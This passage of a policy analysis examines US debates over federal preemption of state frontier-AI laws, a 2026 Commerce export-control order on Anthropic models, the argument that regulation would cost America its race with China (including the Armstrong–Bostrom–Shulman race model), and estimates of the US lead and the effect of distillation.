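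CCIA's table sorts the 1,134 bills by state, not by subject, so it doesn't show how many concerned frontier developers. Fewer than one in eight had become law by July. A count of AI laws can also include laws that protect against regulation as well as laws that impose it. Montana's Right to Compute Act, for example, limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers.

The number is more relevant to a company that sells hiring software or medical chatbots in forty states. The US Chamber of Commerce's estimate of the cost of a patchwork of state laws is also about that kind of company. Crenshaw describes how the Chamber extrapolated to the whole country from one study's projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. That law, which Colorado has since replaced, regulated uses of AI, not frontier models.

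### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035, but this counts $561 billion in extra tax revenue as savings. The other $39 billion would come from paying contractors less.

CCIA based its tax figure on a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. It assumed the gain would grow steadily to that level, adding about $3.2 trillion of output over the decade, and counted 17.3% of that total as tax revenue.

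Penn Wharton estimated AI's whole effect on the economy, but CCIA credits all of it to Congress preempting state laws. That would be correct only if AI added nothing to GDP for ten years without preemption. CCIA itself reports that American workers who use AI are already 15% more productive on average, and that gain came without preemption.

The $39 billion figure rests on a much milder assumption, that preemption would increase AI adoption among contractors by 20%. If preemption also made AI's total gain 20% larger, it would be responsible for one-sixth of the final gain, and the extra tax would be about $94 billion. If it were responsible for 1% of the final gain, the extra tax would be $5.6 billion. CCIA offers no measurement of any state law's effect on adoption that would help choose between these figures.

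Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion. The estimate more than doubled mainly because CCIA switched to a different forecast of AI's benefits, and both times it attributed the whole forecast gain in GDP to preemption. CCIA worries that a contractor might have to certify one model for California and another for New York. None of the three frontier laws requires anyone to certify a model for use in a state, so very little of the $600 billion could come from preempting them.

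### From a moratorium to a floor

Supporters of preemption have asked for less each time they have gone to Congress.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace |
|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, at first for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate how developers build models, for three years |
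| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b), July 2026 | "New substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Revised outline, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the yearly defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that any new moratorium would probably need to include some substantive federal policy to have a realistic chance of passing.

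President Trump then pressured the states directly through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 a White House framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported.

Neither document repealed a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before a court rules. Colorado rewrote its AI law while suits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were pending.

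Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wrote HB 286, a bill with much the same thresholds, safety plan and reporting deadline as California's law. It also would have required a child protection plan for popular chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Every member who voted on the bill in a House committee supported it, but it died in the Senate.

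Utah could have fixed any inconsistency by deleting the child protection plan and copying California's wording for the rest. The White House instead called the bill unfixable, which suggests that it opposed state frontier rules in general, at a time when no federal ones existed to replace them. Fiefia won a state Senate primary in June with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

The FRONTIER Act offered federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. Section 9(b) would leave states free to enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the companies and people who use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. Saxena reported that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, although the word "new", taken alone, might seem to spare laws already in force.

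In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan's 19 November outline then changed Section 9(b) to floor preemption, which overrides weaker state rules but leaves stronger ones in force.

A federal floor would do little for critics of the patchwork of state laws, because it would remove the mildest rules, which burden developers least, and keep the demanding ones. It would do more for people in states without a frontier law, since federal officials could enforce a minimum on their behalf. A floor could also be hard to apply. Suppose federal law requires a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, while a state requires one within 24 hours but only if someone gets hurt. The state rule has a stricter deadline but covers fewer events, so whether a court kept it could depend on whether the court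 compared the deadlines or the number of reports.

### The states' reply

Defenders of state laws say the realistic alternative to a patchwork is no law at all. New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* calls the usual comparison a false choice, because Congress has produced "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". Congress has passed no frontier statute since. At a debate on 1 December 2026, Fiefia and Butler both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any bill would be.

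State lawmakers also fear that courts would read a narrow preemption clause broadly. Fiefia and 202 others, from 42 states, warned in June that the technology industry would "weaponize" the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act to strike down state measures. The worry is reasonable because many state laws cover both how a system is built and how it is used. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests its model. Some conservatives oppose preemption too. Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* in the Washington Examiner.

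Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". They have been useful to Congress, which took most of its draft frontier duties from the three state laws. But an experiment normally involves comparing people who get a treatment with people who don't. A frontier developer publishes one safety plan and releases one model for the whole country, so Illinois's audit will protect people in Iowa as much as people in Illinois. Comparing the two states therefore won't show the audit's effect on safety, although Illinois can still find out what an audit costs and whether auditors can do the job.

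Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Under that division, Congress should write frontier laws, and the main reason for a state to pass one is that Congress hasn't. This is a good argument for state laws that give way once equivalent federal duties take effect, and an equally good one against freezing state laws before then. Butler goes further and wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts settle direct conflicts, since federal law already overrides state laws that contradict it.

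### Restriction without a statute

Blocking a federal statute would not guarantee that developers can release what they like. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't sort its customers by nationality in time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days earlier the White House had chosen voluntary reviews of new models and disclaimed mandatory licensing.

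*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute, which was about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs an export licence. The department had mostly used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might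 reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national. It's also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the department power over remote access.

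Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak, because the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the government has a better argument for controlling particular dangerous outputs, since these might count as information needed to build controlled cyber tools. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

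The restrictions lasted 18 days. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, but kept the option of reimposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In the earlier budget example, losing a new model for 18 days would cost the developer about $15 million in revenue, or $7.5 million after computing costs, which is most of what it would spend in a year complying with all three state laws.

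An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could last longer, but the developer could make the Secretary justify it at a hearing. The June letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review scheme. That makes participation much less voluntary. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request.

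Someone who opposes all binding rules can consistently oppose this order too. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, objects to a government "kill-switch" that officials could use whenever someone finds a flaw in a model. Such a person should want Congress to pass a statute narrowing the export power, since leaving the law as it is preserves that power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be able to use only private orders to one company at a time.

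Published rules would not automatically end such orders. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers and left export law unchanged, officials who wanted to stop a release could choose whichever power had fewer conditions. To make the process predictable, Congress would also have to say when Commerce may use export controls to cut off access to a model.

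## The argument from competition with China

In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models to keep foreigners from using them. Many opponents of binding rules share the worry about foreign rivals, and about China in particular, but they conclude that the government should leave American developers alone so that they stay ahead. Their argument has five premises:

1. Leading in AI brings a decisive or lasting advantage.
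2. Binding rules slow American developers.
3. China would not slow down as much.
4. The United States would then lose its lead.
5. Losing it would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2023 that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House asked for a federal policy to stop China from benefiting when American companies have to obey "overly burdensome state laws". The writer Leighton Woodhouse quotes both in an essay attacking the argument. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts".

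The argument returned in September 2026, after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow down. President Trump opposed a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Reuters reported Johnson's and Bessent's statements, as cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

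Someone can accept that there is a race and still support some rules. Bessent's demand for accountability would be compatible with a liability law, and Johnson was objecting to a moratorium, which few bills propose. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the same hearing he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

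### What the United States would win

An AI race has a finish line if the first country to reach some level of AI can never be caught. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces President Biden's chip export controls partly to the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people) would gain "irreversible dominance". Recursive self-improvement could produce such a finish line, because if AI took over AI research in one country, that country's lead might grow from a few months to years.

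A continuing competition has no finish line. Countries have competed for decades to build better aircraft, and one that falls behind can catch up. Jensen Huang seems to see AI this way. Woodhouse quotes him as saying in 2025 that he didn't think it mattered who got there first.

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of race. Suppose the United States would reach a finish line in 24 months and China in 30. A rule that delayed American developers by two months would not change the winner, but one that delayed them by seven months would. In a continuing competition, a two-month delay would do some harm immediately, but the country could make up the lost time later. Sacks's claim that every month counts therefore fits either a continuing competition or a race to a finish line in which nobody knows how large the lead is, so each lost month adds a little to the chance of losing. He probably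 means something closer to the second. In that case, a month's delay is a risk to weigh, and the risk from a short delay could be small.

People also disagree about what it means to lead in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, hospitals and phones. Duties on frontier developers mostly threaten the first kind of lead, which is in capability. Someone worried about adoption has more reason to oppose rules on hospitals and employers that use AI, such as Colorado's original law.

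Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI regulation at GovAI, thinks American debates mix the two up. Her example is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and people cite this as a sign that China will win. But China is short of advanced chips, and extra power can't make up for the shortage.

Amodei fears a Chinese lead mainly for military reasons. He thinks it would let China dominate democracies, for example with drones guided by AI. Bauschard replies that a better model isn't enough to build drones, which also need minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. He would be more worried by a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from. The argument is indeed much stronger when its supporters can name such a gap. Anthropic adds a political reason, that the countries in the lead can shape the rules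 and norms for AI. That advantage would last even if the race has no end point, though it would be much less decisive.

### How much a rule slows a developer

A pause on training would delay American developers' progress by as long as it lasted. An approval regime would slow them less, because a company waiting for permission to release one model could keep training the next, though with less revenue to pay for it. A duty to publish a safety plan would barely slow them. In the earlier budget example, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spent 0.15% of it on complying with three state laws. Even if all of that money came out of research, it would hardly delay the next model.

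Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. The estimate is a rough guess by a writer who sympathises with the advocates, but opponents would have to show that it is far too low before they could use the second premise to object to disclosure.

Some binding rules, such as security requirements, could protect the American lead. If China stole the weights of the best American model, it would catch up with that model at once. If a security requirement slowed a developer by two weeks but prevented a theft that would have saved its Chinese rivals six months, the requirement would keep the United States further ahead than having no rule.

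*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that OpenAI has also used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material. Almost any law burdens companies in some way, so unless the argument includes an estimate of how much a particular rule slows development, it would count equally against taxes and fire codes. When OpenAI complains about state laws, it also overlooks that the frontier laws cover Chinese developers, at least on paper, although a state would find it harder to collect a fine from a company in China.

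### A model in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which teams can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

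The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise, a disaster harms everyone equally. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI affects the outcome.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The fifth premise, about how bad it would be to lose the lead, is in effect a claim that *e* is high.

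Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Each extra win is worth *s*, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, and each of those wins is now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.01 × 0.5. While *s* is above 0.5, the gain is larger than the loss, and both teams keep cutting. They stop at 0.5, where neither can do better by changing only its own safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

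For *n* teams, the safety level is *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Five teams would settle at a safety level of 0.2, with an 80% chance of disaster. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would take every precaution. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider regulation, but their two-team case can easily include it. Suppose the teams are the United States and China, and a law requires a safety level of at least 0.9.

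| Who must obey the rule | American safety | Chinese safety | Chance that the US wins | Chance of disaster | Value to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 10% | 0.45 |
| Only the US, and China adjusts | 0.9 | 0.75 | 36% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Only the US, and China does not adjust | 0.9 | 0.5 | 18% | 43% | 0.16 |

In this example, a rule that binds both countries leaves each with the same chance of winning and makes both much better off. Whether a rule that binds only the United States makes sense depends on how China reacts, which is the subject of the third premise. If China sees the rule and responds in its own interest, it becomes more careful too, since it no longer has to cut so many corners to win. The United States then wins less often than it would with no rule but does better overall, even though it thinks a Chinese success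 is as bad as a disaster. If China carries on as before, the United States does worse than it would with no rule.

The model also supports an argument against disclosure. In the original case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities. A law that made developers publish capability tests might therefore encourage racing. But developers already advertise their scores, and incident reports disclose dangers rather than capabilities. The teams in the model also know from the start exactly how risky it is to cut corners. Real developers don't, and they might become more careful if they learned from a rival's accident.

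The model's largest omission is the United States' lead over China, since both sides' capabilities are drawn from the same range. In the model, a follower can't copy the leader's work, and a team that comes second gets nothing from its own AI. Every precaution in it also slows a team down, although better containment might have spared OpenAI its two-week training pause. The highest value of *e* is 1, at which a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, so the model doesn't cover anyone who would rather have the disaster than a Chinese victory.

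### China's own rules

China already regulates its AI developers, and the third premise is weak if that regulation is heavy. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. No American state requires a frontier developer to register a model and wait before releasing it. Under a technical standard for the Chinese assessment, a developer is expected to keep a bank of questions that its model should refuse, and to show that the model refuses at least 95% of them.

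Since September 2025, AI services in China have also had to put visible labels on text, images, audio and video made by AI, and hidden markers in the files. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft of these rules would have required companies to tell users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a person if a user talked of suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents because of the rules.

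Very little of this concerns catastrophic risk. The registration tests mainly cover banned political content, discrimination, privacy and other people's legal rights. Labels help people recognise fake videos but don't help contain an agent. The 2023 measures exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not cover an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which came from internal tests. China's AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary.

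Woodhouse is right that China regulates AI heavily, and its developers have produced strong models even though they need permission before launch. That is good evidence against the claim that any binding rule would cost a country its ability to compete. It is much weaker evidence about whether China would slow its frontier training if the United States did. China's current pace already reflects its current rules, so those rules would not offset the effect of a new American rule.

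A joint slowdown would avoid the problem, but The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify it, because satellites can measure emissions but can't see a training run's progress, and China would not admit inspectors. The article concludes that an agreement would slow only the United States. Amodei also treats verification as a serious difficulty. This objection applies to a treaty but not to a domestic duty to report incidents, which doesn't depend on China doing the same.

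### The rhetoric of the race and the sale of chips

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He says the stronger versions of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West and don't match how China describes its own aims. Many of the people who promote them, he adds, stand to gain from investment and looser regulation. He sees the race to AGI that does exist as mostly among American companies.

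Ó hÉigeartaigh's last point is a problem for the argument. If American companies are mainly racing one another, a federal rule would bind nearly everyone in the race, as in the second row of the table. His point about China's aims is less of a problem. The third premise requires only that Chinese developers keep improving their models while American developers slow down, and the Chinese developers might do that simply to make money, even if China isn't racing for dominance.

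China's aims could also change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" after Amodei's September essay. Beijing has its own interest in discouraging American competition, so the complaint is weak evidence that China isn't competing.

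A separate criticism is that some people who cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI also want to sell it chips. Woodhouse says this of Sacks, who warned that the United States would lose first place in the world if it lost the AI race, yet wanted to let Nvidia sell China all but its latest generation of chips. The US government has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

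Sacks answers that Chinese developers who rely on American chips will stay dependent on American technology. Woodhouse replies that the Chinese government doesn't want that dependence and that China buys fewer Nvidia chips than it legally could. This weakens Sacks's answer, but it also means legal sales add less to China's computing power than the charge implies.

The inconsistency affects which policy should come first, but it doesn't make any of the five premises false. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If that is right, a government that wants to protect the lead should restrict chips before it gives up safety rules, since restricting chips reduces sales but not safety. The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to someone who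 opposes both chip sales and binding rules, or to Huang, who wants to sell the chips but never claimed that the race mattered.

### Amodei's limit on pacing

Amodei accepts most of the argument but still wants American developers to slow down. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, partly because Chinese projects would risk the loss of control that American companies are trying to prevent. But he thinks democracies can still slow down on their own, as far as their lead over China allows. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to check them, without halting training.

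If the United States were six months ahead of China, it could spend three months on extra safety work and still be three months ahead. Similarly, in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's level of safety is proportional to its lead, up to complete safety.

American developers have a limited lead over China, which they can use up by slowing down. A rule that made American progress 10% slower would shorten the lead by 1.2 months each year, so a six-month lead would be gone in five years. This assumes that China's speed stays the same and that the United States does nothing to rebuild its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, both argue that a slowdown would shorten the lead by less than this calculation implies.

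Amodei wants to widen the lead with stricter chip controls and action against distillation, to gain more time. Qian asked supporters of this approach in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent reason not to slow down. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by specifying in advance how large the lead must be, though they would have to agree on how to measure it.

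A larger American lead may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI work before the advantage became permanent. He adds that Amodei seems to assume China would control its powerful AI well enough to win wars with it, even though Amodei also warns that such systems may escape everyone's control. Amodei mentions both outcomes, but the first is a stronger argument against a safety rule, because losing the lead to a China that controlled its AI could mean military defeat. If neither country could control its AI, it would matter much less which one built it first.

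The fifth premise therefore requires comparing probabilities as well as harms. Suppose a rule cut the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points and raised the chance of losing the lead by one. The rule would be worth having unless losing the lead were more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. A disclosure duty that barely affected the lead could be worth having even if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe only slightly.

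In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The same essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Only the speed limits and the pacing would deliberately use up any of the United States' lead over China. Someone who thinks the country can't give up even a month of that lead could reject those two parts and still accept the rest.

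## How far ahead the United States is and what a slowdown would cost

Whether the United States can give up a month of its lead over China depends partly on how long that lead is. Researchers usually measure it the way they measure the lag between open and closed models, by counting back to when an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese one does now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap, which is the time China will need to match today's best American model, matters more for policy but is less certain because it is a forecast.

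Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, partly because of when models were released. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 on Epoch's general index in September 2025, about five months after OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. If no better Chinese model came out by the end of the year, the gap would have grown to eight months just because time had passed.

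The scores are also imprecise. With the margin of error, Epoch's score for Qwen3-Max ranges from 139.8 to 153.2. The best American score rose by about a point a month between April and November 2025, so that range equals roughly a year of American progress. The range for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is narrower but still equals about four months.

Counting from public release can understate the lead. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese developer finishes and releases an equally good one in September. The release dates are six months apart, but the Chinese developer was eight months behind. ChinaTalk argues that something like this happens often, because OpenAI and Anthropic hold their best models for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds two months to the lead, based on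 a personal estimate.

Other estimates are mostly within a few months of Epoch's. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a lag of three to six months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could grow to nine months, as the United States makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips and copy models. Developers' own claims are less reliable. Moonshot said its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint US-UK government assessment put it about six months behind on cyber tasks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

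### What Chinese developers get from American ones

Chinese developers can follow closely partly because someone is ahead of them. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

The most disputed part of this is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The defence think tank CNAS (2026) explains that the developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the stronger model. Distillation is cheap because the stronger model's developer has already paid for reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of trial and error. American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, according to the Hindustan Times article. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

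In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with its models by Chinese companies that it accused of distillation. In September it reported that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw the practice, and it can't see what the companies did with the data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that the campaigns disclosed in February had very mixed effects. Independent evidence does indicate that distillation is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The companies used it largely to make smaller models that are cheaper to run.

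Chinese developers also benefit in other ways:

- **Methods.** After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).
- **Second-hand training data.** American developers pay high prices for new datasets and for the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk says that suppliers often sell the same material more widely, and far more cheaply, months later.
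- **Theft.** A report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank known as IFP, warns that well-resourced state attackers can currently steal a model's weights.

Chinese companies depend on American chips too, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. But slower American research wouldn't reduce that supply. If American developers bought fewer chips, Chinese companies might find it easier to rent chips abroad, unless export rules prevented it.

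### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP has also estimated how much distillation helps China. ChinaTalk sets out the steps:

1. The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.
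4. The remaining lead is therefore about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch observes.

Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so with a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Recovering half the lead through distillation is then worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The third step is the weakest. IFP relied on scarce evidence, including experiments in which DeepSeek trained other models on the output of its own R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examined the same experiments and found that the saving in compute ranged from several-fold on a science test to a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. It concluded only that the evidence "weakly" suggests a several-fold saving across a broad set of skills. DeepSeek could also see all of R1's reasoning, whereas American developers now hide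 much of their models' reasoning. Distillation also works less well for small models. On a competition mathematics test, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

The conversion from compute to months is also unreliable. IFP's report on automated research uses different figures: a compute advantage of about 10 times, a current lead of about eight months, and about seven more months if the United States could counter distillation. It attributes the last figure to an American industry estimate. These figures imply a lead of about 15 months without distillation, but at 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold compute advantage should give only about 11.

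The first step has a different problem. It compares groups of companies, which can hide how much compute any one project has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that capability depends on the compute concentrated in a single project. If China pooled its chips so that its largest project had a quarter of its American rival's compute, rather than a sixteenth, the American lead from compute would fall to 6.5 months even without distillation.

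The match with Epoch's figure supports the estimate only mildly, because a 10-month lead from compute, with distillation recovering 3.5 of those months, would match it just as well.

### Limits on compute or methods

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government restricts what developers can use, such as compute or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it. The illustrative calculations below use IFP's numbers and are not ChinaTalk's.

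Cutting compute costs less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more of it.

| Share of compute American developers give up | Remaining advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation still recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| A quarter | 12 times | 11.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
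| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | 0 |

American developers could give up half their compute and still be about three months ahead. Their lead would shrink only once, as long as both countries' compute then grew at the same rate.

A limit on methods might instead slow American progress for as long as it lasts. What happens to the lead then depends on how much Chinese progress slows in response:

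*lead afterwards = lead now − American progress given up × (1 − d)*

Here *d* is the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. If American developers work at half speed for two years, they lose 12 months of progress. China gains 12 months on them if *d* is zero, because its own pace doesn't change, and gains nothing if *d* is 100%, because it slows just as much. The next table shows how large *d* must be for China not to overtake the United States. The starting leads are Epoch's smallest gap, its average gap, and its average gap plus ChinaTalk's two months.

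| Slowdown | American progress given up | *d* needed with a 4-month lead | With a 7-month lead | With a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slower for five years | 6 months | 33% | None | None |
| Half speed for two years | 12 months | 67% | 42% | 25% |
| Half speed for three years | 18 months | 78% | 61% | 50% |
| Full pause for two years | 24 months | 83% | 71% | 63% |

Nobody has measured *d*. IFP's finding that distillation closes half the gap implies that *d* is 50% only if distillation always recovers half of whatever lead would otherwise exist, so that Chinese progress slows by half as much as American progress. If it instead always recovers a fixed 6.5 months, *d* is zero and China closes the gap at full speed. The second assumption must fail eventually, because copying a model can't by itself produce a better one. Amodei made a similar point in his July statement for Anthropic,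 writing that distillation can bring China within a few months of the frontier but not level with it.

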